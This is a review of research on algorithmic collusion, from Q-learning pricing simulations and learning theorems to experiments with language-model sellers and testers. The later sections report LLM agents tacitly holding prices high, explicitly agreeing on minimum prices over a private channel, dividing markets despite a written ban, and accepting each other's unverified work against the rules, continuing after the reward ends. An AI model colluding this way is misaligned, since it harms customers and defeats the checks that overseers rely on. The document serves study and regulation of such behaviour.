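The simulated network has seven nodes and four generators. Each generator's program chooses how far to bid above the generator's true cost, and an operator then meets demand as cheaply as the bids and transmission lines allow. The programs use neural networks instead of tables. Each program's inputs include its own past bids and profits and the past prices at every node, but not rivals' bids. During training, the part of each program that estimates values can use information about the whole market, so the programs are fully independent only when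 bidding.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou trained programs for 18 versions of the market, with and without line limits and with three levels of demand and of cost differences. Each version ran for 100,000 periods. Markups over competitive bidding were modest without line limits and much larger with them. This makes sense, since any three of the generators can meet even the highest demand if power can flow freely. They then chose the three most suspicious markets, all with line limits, and applied three tests:

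1. **Punishment.** One generator switches for a while to whatever bid maximizes its immediate profit. If the others are colluding, they should bid lower for a time, reduce its profit and later return to their old bids.
2. **Short sight.** The programs train again with very little memory and almost no weight on the future. If collusion kept prices high, bids should become more competitive.
3. **Repeated best replies.** Starting from the learned bids, the generators take turns switching to their most profitable immediate bid. If they had been colluding, the first to switch should gain, but profits should later fall below their starting level.

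The two low-demand markets showed punishment. In one of them, two rivals lowered their bids sharply while the third hardly reacted. Repeated best replies also brought profits below the learned level in both markets, though less clearly in one. The medium-demand market showed neither sign, despite its high prices.

In the second test, bids did not fall consistently when the programs lost their memory and foresight, but the punishments disappeared. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou count this as support for collusion in the two low-demand markets. The test also shows that bids could stay high without punishment, and they attribute much of this to the line limits. A regulator who broke up the collusion might therefore find that prices hardly fell, whereas adding line capacity could reduce them.

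Because the researchers picked the three markets for being suspicious, the two-out-of-three result does not show how common collusion would be in real electricity markets. The profit index of 85% calls for the same caution, since it depends on a list of prices, an exploration schedule and a rival that the researchers chose. Den Boer and colleagues would also require anyone who calls a program collusive to show that it does well against reasonable competitors, or to explain why a firm would use it anyway.

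In a simulation, researchers can read a pricing program's whole strategy and replay a market with one price changed, which nobody can do with human managers. Calvano and colleagues suggest that antitrust agencies subpoena a firm's pricing program and test it in a simulation that closely copies the firm's industry.

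## Theorems on collusion: which learning rules must compete and which can keep prices high

Simulated sellers using Q-learning often reached high prices, while sellers using other programs mostly did not. Changing one feature of a program could reverse the result. Recent theorems help explain these differences. One shows that a broad class of learners can't collude and another that collusion is inevitable, but they don't conflict because they rest on different assumptions about the learners.

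### Learners that have to compete

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) require only that a learner be domination-avoiding, meaning that it almost stops charging empirically dominated prices. One price is empirically dominated by another if the other would have earned more on all but a tiny share of past plays, given what the rival actually charged.

More exactly, an action is δ-dominated after t plays if some other action would have given a strictly higher payoff on all but at most δt of those plays. For every ε > 0 there must be a δ > 0 such that, whatever its rivals do, the learner chooses δ-dominated actions on at most a fraction ε of plays in the long run.

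In the two sellers' game, the low price earns 0.25 more than the high price, whichever price the rival sets. The high price is therefore dominated from the first play, and domination-avoiding sellers end up pricing low, even if the high price has earned more in their own records.

With more than two prices, the learners give up high prices in stages. Suppose two sellers have no costs, every customer buys from one of them, and a seller that charges p against a rival's q gets a share 1/(1 + e^(p−q)) of the customers. The Nash price is 2. If the highest possible price is 10, the best reply to it is about 8.05, and the best reply to any lower price is lower still. So 8.05 earns more than any higher price whatever the rival charges, and both sellers abandon the prices above it. Once neither charges more than 8.05, 6.37 earns more than any higher price, so they abandon the prices above 6.37 too.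 The highest remaining price keeps falling towards 2, through 4.99, 3.92, 3.15 and 2.65, while the lowest remaining price rises towards 2.

Nisan and Zerah prove that in any finite game, if all players are domination-avoiding, the share of plays on which they use an action removed by repeated elimination of dominated actions goes to zero. The main step is to show that a price that does well only against abandoned prices does worse than another price on nearly every play, so it becomes empirically dominated too.

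For pricing, the result covers two sellers with equal costs and equally attractive products under logit demand, which includes the main market that Calvano and colleagues simulated. Prices end up within two steps of the Nash price on the price list. On Calvano and colleagues' list of 15 prices, that means at most about 1.55, compared with a monopoly price of 1.93. The theorem does not narrow the possible outcomes in a game like the stag hunt, where elimination removes nothing. It also does not limit how long convergence can take. Den Boer and colleagues' Exp3 sellers still had a profit index of 0.37 against each other, probably because the index included a long early period of nearly random pricing.

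The class contains many standard algorithms:

- Fictitious play always chooses the best reply to the rival's record of past actions.
- Mean-based rules avoid any action whose average payoff clearly trails another's. They include Exp3, multiplicative weights (which multiplies an action's weight by more, the better it did) and follow the perturbed leader (which adds random noise to each action's total and picks the highest).
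- Multiplicative weights with a shrinking learning rate also belongs to the class, though it is no longer mean-based.
- A domination-avoiding learner stays in the class if it runs a separate copy of itself for each of a finite number of situations, such as the last pair of prices.

Reward-inaction with a fixed step size is not in the class. Two sellers using it with a step size of 0.5 have about a 4% chance of charging the high price forever, so the share of dominated choices can't be made as small as the definition requires.

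Calvano and colleagues' Q-learning programs remembered the last pair of prices, but memory alone would not have taken them out of the class of domination-avoiding learners. Nisan and Zerah attribute the programs' collusion to foresight. A Q-learner can forgo the gain from undercutting to avoid a price war, but a domination-avoiding learner can't turn down an immediate gain for a later one. Nisan and Zerah compare this inability to failing the "Marshmallow test", in which a child gets a larger treat for waiting.

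### Why low regret is not enough

A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing its best single action. A no-regret learner's regret per play shrinks to zero. No-regret learning rules out collusion between the two sellers, because each time a seller priced high, it would have earned 0.25 more by pricing low. If it keeps pricing high on a tenth of plays, its regret stays at 0.025 per play.

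This stops working with more prices. Nisan and Zerah prove that no-regret learners can keep prices arbitrarily high in the market where the Nash price is 2. For example, both sellers could charge 10 on ten plays out of eleven and 100 on the other. Each would earn 5 when the price is 10 and 50 when it is 100, an average of 9.09, compared with 1 at the Nash price. A seller that always charged 8 would have averaged about 7.1, and one that always charged 95 would have averaged about 8.6, because it would have sold almost nothing when the other seller charged 10. No single price does better than 9.09, so neither seller has any regret.

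Yet each seller could have earned more on every play. A seller that charged 8 whenever it had charged 10 would have earned about 7 on those plays instead of 5. Swap regret measures how much a learner would have gained from such replacements. Nisan and Zerah show that every learner whose swap regret per play goes to zero is domination-avoiding.

The counterexample needs unusual learners. It relies on a general result that, for any pattern of play that leaves no regret, some pair of no-regret rules can produce it. Each rule might, for instance, contain the same schedule of 10s and 100s and follow it as long as the other does. Firms that installed such rules would already have agreed on prices. Nisan and Zerah ran two ordinary no-regret rules, multiplicative weights and follow the perturbed leader, for a million plays in Calvano and colleagues' market, and prices converged to the Nash level.

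### Spontaneous coupling

Sellers can keep prices high without memory or foresight. Banchio and Mantegazza's *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* considers two sellers who can each charge 0.5 or 2. The sellers have no costs. Total demand is 3 minus the lower price, and they split it if their prices are equal.

| | B charges 2 | B charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 2** | 1, 1 | 0, 1.25 |
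| **A charges 0.5** | 1.25, 0 | 0.625, 0.625 |

Each seller keeps an estimate of what each price earns and charges the price with the higher estimate. After each play, it moves the estimate for the price it charged part of the way towards the profit it received and leaves the other estimate unchanged.

Suppose both sellers start with profit estimates of 1.25 for the low price and 0.9 for the high one, and after each play move the estimate for the price they charged a tenth of the way toward what they earned. Both price low and earn 0.625, so after eight plays their estimate for the low price has fallen below 0.9. Both then switch to the high price, earn 1, and stay there. They have never undercut each other, so they have no reason to think that undercutting is better. If the estimate for the high price had started at 0.5, they would have stayed at the low price.

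The sellers can also recover from being out of step, so this outcome does not require identical starting points. Suppose both value the high price at 1, but after a few random experiments, A values the low price at 1.01 and B values it at 0.95. A undercuts B, which earns nothing. B's estimate for the high price falls to 0.9, so it cuts its price too. On three of the following plays, one seller returns to the high price alone and earns nothing, which leaves both sellers' estimates for that price at 0.81. Meanwhile, joint low pricing lowers both estimates for the low price. Both sellers return to the high price on the fourteenth play.

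Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. While both sellers price low, they hardly ever test the high price, so their estimates of its value still date from when both were charging it. Their estimates of the low price's value fall quickly because they use it all the time.

To prove that this can last, they study the mean dynamics of two learners who start with the same estimates and choose at random on a fixed share of plays. The dynamics change abruptly at the boundary where a learner's two estimates are equal. On part of this boundary, the motion on both sides points towards it, so the learners slide along it. If random choices are rare enough, the boundary contains a resting point, which corresponds to the cycles of high and low prices in actual play.

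Their theorem covers a family of prisoner's dilemmas that includes the earlier two sellers' game once the payoffs are rescaled. In that game, coupling is possible as long as each seller chooses at random on fewer than about 42% of plays. When each chooses at random on 10% of plays, sellers who start in the right region prefer the high price about 97% of the time.

Coupling can also lead agents to divide a market. Banchio and Mantegazza simulated two advertisers choosing which of three keywords to bid on. Bidding on all three was the dominant strategy, but in 18 of 50 runs each advertiser learned not to bid on the other's brand keyword. This doubled their expected profits.

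**Feedback on unplayed prices.** Now suppose each seller calculates after every play what the price it didn't choose would have earned, and updates both estimates at the same speed. While both sellers price high, their estimates for the low price rise towards 1.25, so they start to undercut each other. Once both price low, their estimates for the high price fall towards zero, because a seller that raised its price alone would sell nothing. The only resting point has both sellers at the low price.

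The general proof tracks the gap between two payoff estimates. When both estimates update at the same speed, the gap moves towards the difference between the actual payoffs against the rival's current behaviour. In the earlier sellers' game, that difference is always 0.25 in favour of the low price. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners with equal speeds find the dominant strategy in any game that has one, as long as the other players keep using all their actions at least occasionally. A related theorem shows that in a market with 100 possible prices and a cost of 2, such sellers must end up at a price of 2.03 or 2.13.

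A seller can get the same effect without knowing demand or its rival's price by dividing each update by the probability with which it chose that price. If it charges the high price on 5% of plays and the low price on 95%, updates for the high price become 19 times as large relative to those for the low price. Exp3 uses a similar correction. Dividing this way also adds noise. For a price chosen 5% of the time, a step of 0.05 becomes 1, which erases everything learned before.

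Reward-inaction avoids coupling in another way, by storing no estimates that could become outdated. Its mean dynamics lead the sellers to the low price.

The main doubt about coupling is how long it lasts. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) objects that Banchio and Mantegazza's approximation requires the learning rate to shrink to zero. With a learning rate of 0.005, simulated play eventually ended in mutual defection, even in a game where the payoff from defecting against a cooperator was only 7% higher than from cooperating. The example with steps of a tenth suggests a reason. Each time a seller returns to the high price alone, its estimate for that price falls by 10%. Five such returns in a row would take the estimate from 1 to 0.59, below the 0.625 from joint low pricing, and the seller would stop returning. Smaller steps make such a run of failures less likely, but perhaps not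 impossible.

### A rival that does not respond

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) describes another way for prices to rise without threats. Quanta Magazine covered the result for general readers in *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025). In the paper's basic market, two sellers have no costs, and one buyer, who will pay up to 1, always buys from the cheaper seller. If the sellers can choose among 100 equally spaced prices, no Nash equilibrium has a price above 0.02.

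Seller A uses a no-regret algorithm. Seller B draws its price from the same distribution on every play, whatever A does. If B picks a price uniformly at random between 0 and 1, A's best price is 0.5. A then sells on half the plays and earns 0.25 per play. B sells on the other half, at an average price of 0.25. The buyer pays about 0.375 on average, far more than at the Nash equilibrium.

B can do better. It can charge exactly 1 on 37% of plays and otherwise draw its price so that, for any x between 0.37 and 1, the overall chance of a price above x is 0.37/x. A then earns about 0.37 at any price in this range, because raising its price reduces its sales in the same proportion. A slight change to B's distribution makes prices just below 1 the most profitable for A, so A settles there. A sells on 37% of plays at nearly 1, and B sells on the rest at 0.58 on average. Each earns 0.37 per play,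 so the buyer pays 0.74 on average. Numerical work by Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also suggests 0.74, although the constants they prove are much smaller.

Their theorem covers any no-regret algorithm for A and any policy for B that earns at least as much as random pricing would. The proof relies on A having to earn nearly as much as its best fixed price would, which is far above zero against B's random prices. A can't earn that much by always pricing low, so it must sometimes price higher, which leaves B room to sell at high prices too.

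If A also has no swap regret, the two algorithms can form a Nash equilibrium, in which neither firm gains by switching to any other algorithm, apart from amounts that become negligible over many plays. A is already playing its best reply to B, which never reacts. B can't do better because no strategy that changes over time beats the best fixed distribution against a learner with no swap regret.

Such an A is domination-avoiding, yet the price is high. Nisan and Zerah's theorem doesn't apply because it requires both sellers to be domination-avoiding. B charges 1 on 37% of plays and never sells at that price, which a domination-avoiding learner would soon stop charging. B's lost sales keep A's price high. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices in the basic market converge to the competitive level when both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms.

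Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that the definition of algorithmic collusion should include such cases. The outcome is collusive, and neither strategy punishes anyone. But B has to find a distribution that exploits the way A learns, and then keep to it even on plays where a lower price would have made a sale. The method also depends on A's best price changing with B's, so it fails in the two-price sellers' game, where A would price low whatever B did.

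### What learners with memory can sustain

Sellers that remember past prices and care about the future can punish each other, which makes many equilibria possible. Under the folk theorem of repeated games, if players are patient enough, almost any feasible combination of average payoffs can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the minimum the others can hold it to. In the two sellers' game, that minimum is 0.25, so equilibrium payoffs can be close to 0.75 each, 0.26 each, or 0.85 for A and 0.45 for B. In the last case, B lets A undercut on two plays out of every five.

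*Algorithmic collusion and a folk theorem from learning with bounded rationality* (Cartea, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of the folk theorem for learners in repeated games with a potential function, such as the sellers' game. The players see each other's actions, remember a limited number of past rounds, and follow a dynamic form of smooth fictitious play, choosing approximately best replies to what they have learned about one another. With enough memory and patience, they can sustain any payoffs that the folk theorem allows. Ordinary fictitious play, which looks only at the immediate payoff, is domination-avoiding and has to compete, but this similar rule with memory and patience does not.

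*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) covers Q-learning without requiring a potential function. For any payoffs the folk theorem allows (with each player's minimum calculated for pure actions), the paper uses an equilibrium with payoffs close to them. This equilibrium needs only finite memory and is strict, so any deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff. If the learners' Q-tables start near the values for this equilibrium and their steps are small and shrinking, then with high probability their preferred actions never change.

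The trigger strategy shows why strictness matters. With a discount factor of 0.95, a seller following it values the high price at 15 after both priced high, compared with 5.75 for undercutting. After any other pair of prices, it values the low price at 5 and the high one at 4.75. As long as no entry is off by more than 0.125, both sellers keep following the trigger strategy. Each then faces a rival whose strategy is in effect fixed, so Q-learning moves the entries towards their correct values. With small learning steps, noise is unlikely to reverse the ranking of the two prices first.

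Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove a similar result for a family of rules that adjust the probabilities of whole strategies. The family includes gradient learning and the replicator dynamics, which are the mean dynamics of reward-inaction. This helps explain why Norman's Cross learners could settle on a collusive pricing rule. Their result is somewhat weaker because the players may not learn what the equilibrium prescribes after histories that never occur.

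Both results still hold if players see only noisy public signals, as long as a suitable strict equilibrium with finite memory exists. Private signals are harder to handle because each player would have to keep updating its beliefs about what the others have seen, which a learner with a short memory can't do.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues conclude that collusion is an "inherent feature" of reinforcement learning by several agents. This goes further than their theorems, which cover only learners that start near the collusive equilibrium. Always pricing low is also a strict equilibrium, so the same argument shows that it is stable. How often ordinary learners would collude depends on how large a region of starting points leads to each equilibrium, which they leave open.

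### Which equilibrium the learners choose

Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, designed a rule that does choose between equilibria. Play is divided into long epochs, and the rule has four steps:

1. Each player follows a fixed strategy for a whole epoch and records what it observes.
2. With some probability, it tests whether its belief about the others' strategies fits the record.
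3. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the player may still draw a new one, with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number and f is an increasing function of the long-run payoff V that it expects.
4. It then adopts a nearly best reply to its belief.

A player that expects to earn more therefore explores less. With ξ = 0.0001, a tested seller that earns an average of 0.25 per play explores with probability 10%, and one that earns 0.75 explores with probability 0.1%. If A earns 0.85 and B earns 0.45, B explores with probability 1.6%, about 40 times as often as A.

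Wang and Wu prove that the stochastically stable states are approximate equilibria in which the worst-off player, as measured by f, does as well as possible. Leaving a state in which everyone's beliefs are accurate takes only one exploration, and the player with the lowest f is most likely to explore. That player may adopt a strategy that contradicts everyone else's beliefs, and a new belief that is also wrong. All beliefs then fail their tests, and the group can move to any other state without further exploration. So how hard it is to leave a state depends only on its worst-off player. The content-and-discontent rule instead favours the highest total payoff.

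A firm could exploit this by using a lower f than its rivals. It would then explore more often at the same profit, and the group would tend to settle on equilibria that pay that firm more.

Wang and Wu apply the rule to repeated Cournot competition, where firms see a noisy public record of everyone's output. They assume that some combination of outputs gives every firm more than its Nash profit. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and observe output accurately enough, the learning parameters can be set so that the lowest profit among the firms in every stochastically stable state is higher than the lowest Nash profit among them. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest they could earn by all producing the same amount, which is often the monopoly level.

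The proof builds a collusive equilibrium and then uses the selection theorem. In the earlier Cournot example, each firm earns 1/9 at the Nash equilibrium and 1/8 if both cut their output from 1/3 to 1/4. A firm that produces 3/8 while the other stays at 1/4 gains 1/64 once. If both firms respond to any deviation with two periods of Nash output, each loses 1/72 in each period. With accurate observation, this deters a firm whose discount factor is above about 0.67. Since the learners select the equilibrium with the highest minimum profit, each must earn at least about as much as it would in this one.

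More memory never lowers the minimum payoff that firms expect in the selected state, because they can always ignore the oldest record and play as before.

"Inevitable" here refers to a limit in which exploration becomes extremely rare. In the example with ξ = 0.0001, wrong test results would have to be rarer than one in ten billion, so the epochs would have to be long. Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method needs a model of the market, coordinated epochs and repeated restarts from an empty history. The calculation also grows quickly. Even without noise, two firms with 13 possible outputs each and a memory of two periods need a plan for 28,731 histories.

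### What each rule needs to know

A learning automaton sees only its own action and payoff. The rules in these theorems range from the same information to far more.

| Rule | What it observes | What else it needs | Proved outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-inaction | own payoffs | small steps | low price in the two sellers' game |
| Separate estimates, updated only when used | own payoffs | rare experiments and a suitable start | high prices possible through coupling |
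| Exp3 | own payoffs | its own choice probabilities | competitive prices if the rival is also domination-avoiding |
| Estimates updated for every price | own payoffs and the rival's price | knowledge of demand | low price in the two sellers' game |
| Q-learning with memory | own payoffs and past prices | a start near the equilibrium | any strict equilibrium can persist |
| Wang and Wu's rule | public signals of output | demand, costs and a common timetable | highest minimum profit |

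The first three rules have the same information about the market but reach different outcomes, so hiding rivals' prices from a program doesn't determine whether it will collude. *Naive Algorithmic Collusion* supports this by showing that bandit learners can consistently learn to collude without any information that they are in a game. More information can lower or raise prices, because knowing a rival's price helps a short-sighted seller calculate what undercutting would earn but also lets a patient seller punish undercutting.

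For sellers without foresight, the theorems reach different results mainly because their learners treat rarely used prices differently. Nisan and Zerah assume that a learner eventually notices when a price would have lost on nearly every play. Banchio and Mantegazza's sellers can fail to notice this because their experience of the high price comes mostly from periods when both were charging it. Sellers with foresight can keep prices high for a different reason, since a patient seller may know exactly what undercutting would earn today and still choose not to do it.

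The two results on patient learners differ in how the learners explore. In Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' result, learners that start near an equilibrium stay near it, so the theorem is consistent with both competition and collusion. Wang and Wu's learners keep leaving every equilibrium, but leave unprofitable ones sooner. These learners need a common timetable, which competing firms would have to arrange with each other or get from a shared supplier.

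## Experiments with language-model agents in repeated markets

A language-model agent is already trained when it enters a market. Its developer has fitted its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to a huge body of text, and the firm that uses it adds instructions in ordinary language. Learning automata and Q-learners, by contrast, start with almost no knowledge and learn by updating stored probabilities or estimates after each play. In the experiments described here, the language-model agent's weights don't change during play. Instead, the agent learns from context, setting each price based on a record of recent rounds and its own earlier notes. It retains what it learns this way only while that text is available to it.

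Language-model agents don't need long training in the market, so one of den Boer and colleagues' main objections to Q-learning doesn't apply to them. But it is harder to tell why they charge high prices. The cause may be what happened in earlier rounds, behavior learned in training, or the wording of the instructions.

### Two experiments from 2024

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents each set one seller's price in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners, where the Nash price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.93. In every period, each agent received its production cost, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. Neither agent knew the demand formula or that its rival was a program, and the two could not communicate.

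Fish and colleagues compared two sets of instructions. Both asked the agent to maximize long-run profit and to explore different strategies. The first also told it not to do anything that undermines profitability, while the second added that a price below the competitor's usually sells more. Prices settled above the Nash level in 21 runs of 300 periods with each set. Profits came close to the monopoly level with the first set. With the second, the average price was 1.69 and the profit index was about 0.55.

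The agents also reacted to each other. Under the first instructions, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by an average cut of about 1 cent in the next period, and the effect faded over several periods. Under the second, the reaction was about 0.2 cents. Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with reward and punishment, but the average reaction looks too weak to deter price cuts. If it were the same for lasting cuts, a seller that permanently cut its price from 1.80 to 1.70 would lead its rival to cut by about 2 cents and would earn about 6% more. When Fish and colleagues paired agents with different instructions, the one with the second instructions charged less and earned more. A large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger response than the ordinary price changes behind these averages.

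In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin and colleagues, 2024), agents chose quantities instead of prices. Two firms sold the same two goods. One firm could make the first good for 40 and the second for 50, and its rival's costs were the reverse. The price of a good was 100 minus half its total output. According to *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which later built on this market, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents divided it between them in all ten reported runs with these costs. Each firm concentrated on the good it made more cheaply, and a typical split was about 80 units to 5.

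The numbers don't clearly show that the agents' division of the market was collusive. The table compares the reported split with two benchmarks calculated from the same costs and demand.

| | Units from cheaper and dearer producer | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 47 and 27 | 63.3 | 1,444 |
| Typical split | 80 and 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 |
| Perfect cartel | 60 and 0 | 70.0 | 1,800 |

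The firms had specialized as a cartel would, but they produced so much that customers paid less than at the Nash equilibrium. A split of 80 to 5 is not a collusive outcome by the definition used for the two sellers.

### Four sellers from four providers

Most earlier experiments gave every seller the same program, but *Who Leads and Who Collects*, from October 2026, mixes different models in one market. Four sellers competed in a larger version of the Calvano market, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash, each the cheapest its provider offered, with reasoning turned off or set to the minimum. The agents saw the last 20 periods and their own short notes, and could not communicate. Each of eleven combinations of models played 20 runs of 200 periods.

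The table covers the last 50 periods. A run counts as settled if sellers changed prices in at most five of them.

| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Settled runs (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
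| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 1 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 2 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

In 14 of the 20 runs with four GPT sellers, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly price that many customers bought nothing. In two runs they fell below cost. The negative index for these sellers therefore isn't evidence of competition. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stuck at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the Nash profit. The agents described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. On average, customers in the all-Gemini market were worse off than they would have been under a monopoly.

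Mixing models did not lower profits in general. The index averaged 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across the uniform ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise found little difference between same-model and mixed pairs in a quantity-setting market. Which models took part mattered more. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped, and they tended to stop higher in markets with two Gemini sellers. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling. The effects of particular mixtures are uncertain, because only the fall in profits with one seller of each model survives a correction for testing seven mixtures, and only on one of two statistical tests.

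Other sellers gained more than the ones that held prices up. When two Gemini sellers faced two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79. DeepSeek's profit index was 0.87 and Gemini's was 0.59. In a market with only DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek's index was 0.24. Across all six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

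Gemini and Claude sellers seldom responded to being undercut. After period 30, a newly undercut seller lowered its own price in the next period only 22% of the time for Gemini and 18% for Claude. Yet a seller charging 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34. Prices in the settled markets therefore seem to have stayed high mainly because no seller tried a large cut, much as reward-inaction learners can lock in to the high price. The outcome was collusive, but there is little evidence that a collusive strategy produced it.

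### A written ban and enforced rules

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether telling agents not to collude makes a difference. They used a two-firm, two-good quantity market modelled on Lin and colleagues', with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash playing against themselves and each other. One group of agents had no rules. A second had instructions that banned collusion and market division. A third had rules enforced by a program, which checked the firms' output every round and could issue warnings, fine a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit (with a minimum of 200), or suspend it from the market. These agents also read a notice of their standing every round, and firms that returned to acceptable behaviour could earn relief from fines.

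The fines are meant to remove the gain from collusion. If collusion adds Δπ to a firm's profit per round, the probability of a sanction times its expected cost must be at least Δπ. A profit-maximizing firm then has no reason to collude, whether or not it agrees with the rule.

The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how far each firm specialized in one good and how concentrated each good's sales were, relative to the Nash equilibrium. Each column of the table covers 90 runs.

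| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with the top score | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban had almost no effect on average, but its effect varied by model. With the ban, GPT-5 Mini's score rose from 2.93 to 3.60, while Grok-4 Fast's fell from 3.20 to 2.40. Enforcement lowered the score in all six pairings through frequent sanctions. The program intervened in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions.

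It is unclear how much customers gained. The score doesn't measure prices, and on Lin and colleagues' figures the split of 80 to 5 would receive the top score despite its low price. Specialization and concentration were also among the signals that triggered sanctions, so firms could improve their score by spreading their output more evenly without competing harder. Fines probably account for part of the fall in profits. The finding that the written ban failed is firmer, because the agents' instructions prohibited exactly the market division that the score measures.

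### Sellers that can talk

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a pricing game for three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices, which makes the collusion explicit rather than tacit.

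The agents had no direct channel, but they matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also counts this as collusion. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of it, because sellers of identical goods with identical costs also charge the same price under strong competition. How far the price was above cost would distinguish the two, but Anthropic doesn't report profits, the number of runs or the model names for this game.

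Anthropic attributes the result to conformity, because agents built on the same model tend to act alike and the usual competition between them disappears. The two UCB sellers with identical records stayed at the high price for a similar reason. But acting alike can also destroy cooperation, as in Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, where the agents all defected at the same time and lowered everyone's rewards.

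### Removing the reward, the partner or the memory

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether collusion ends when its original cause does, using a code-testing task rather than a market. Two agents each tested a piece of code and then judged whether the other had done its task correctly. The rules allowed an agent to accept the other's work only after reading the complete log of its tests. Logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but messages were limited to 200, so the agents could not send each other complete logs and the rules permitted only rejection. However, agents earned points for correct verdicts, and the work was usually sound, so accepting it usually earned points.

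Cahyono counted an episode as collusive if both agents accepted. Once a pair had two collusive episodes, Cahyono saved its history and continued it under various conditions, using 15 histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
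| Reward ends, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward ends, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward ends, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the collusion but not to sustain it. This persistence may depend on the task. In a small trial with database searches, GPT-6-Luna almost entirely stopped colluding once it was told that the reward had ended.

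Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory. After the reward ended, the new agent never accepted unverified work, but its experienced partner still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of verdicts for the three models. If the reward continued, collusion usually returned. With one experienced agent, it returned within five episodes in 13 of 15 Gemini runs and 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 4 of 15 and 2 of 15 when both agents were new. DeepSeek pairs always colluded again within five episodes, even when both agents were new.

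Q-learners cope worse with an unfamiliar partner, since what Calvano and colleagues' sellers had learned applied mostly to their old partners. The language-model agents had concluded more generally that a summary is enough evidence, and they could apply that conclusion to any partner.

Deleting both agents' entire memories ended collusion in every history. Deleting only part of them usually didn't, although GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding once it lost its past messages. In another trial with five of that model's histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped colluding by the fourth episode after the reward ended. Their memory of the rewarded episodes had sustained the collusion, which faded as those episodes dropped out of the record.

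For a Q-learner, it matters which memory one wipes. Its record of the last prices is only the situation it is reacting to. Its learned strategy is in the table of estimates, and clearing that would return it to its starting point. In a language-model agent, what it learned during play is in the text, while its weights survive any wipe. A wiped agent therefore returns to whatever its training and instructions make it do first. In the code task that was to follow the rule. (Cahyono did not test Q-learners, so the comparison for wiped memory rests on how they work.)

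Cahyono also tested two sellers run by GPT-6-Luna in the market that Fish and colleagues used, where the default behavior was quite different. New sellers started with prices above the monopoly level, near the price ceiling mentioned in their instructions. In three of five markets, prices later fell to roughly the monopoly level, but replacing one or both sellers in those markets raised them again. A regulator who ordered firms to reset such agents could therefore raise prices.

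### Training, instructions or experience

Fish and colleagues tested two sets of instructions with the same model in the same market, which isolates the effect of wording. The sets differed by a few sentences, but one led to an average price of 1.69 and the other to near-monopoly profits. The effect of wording is hard to predict, however. When they asked agents with a variant of the second instructions to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder, the average price hardly changed, though the agents mentioned price wars in their notes 1.7 times as often. Wording also can't explain the differences between models in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, because all four had the same instructions, adapted from the version that had produced the higher prices in 2024.

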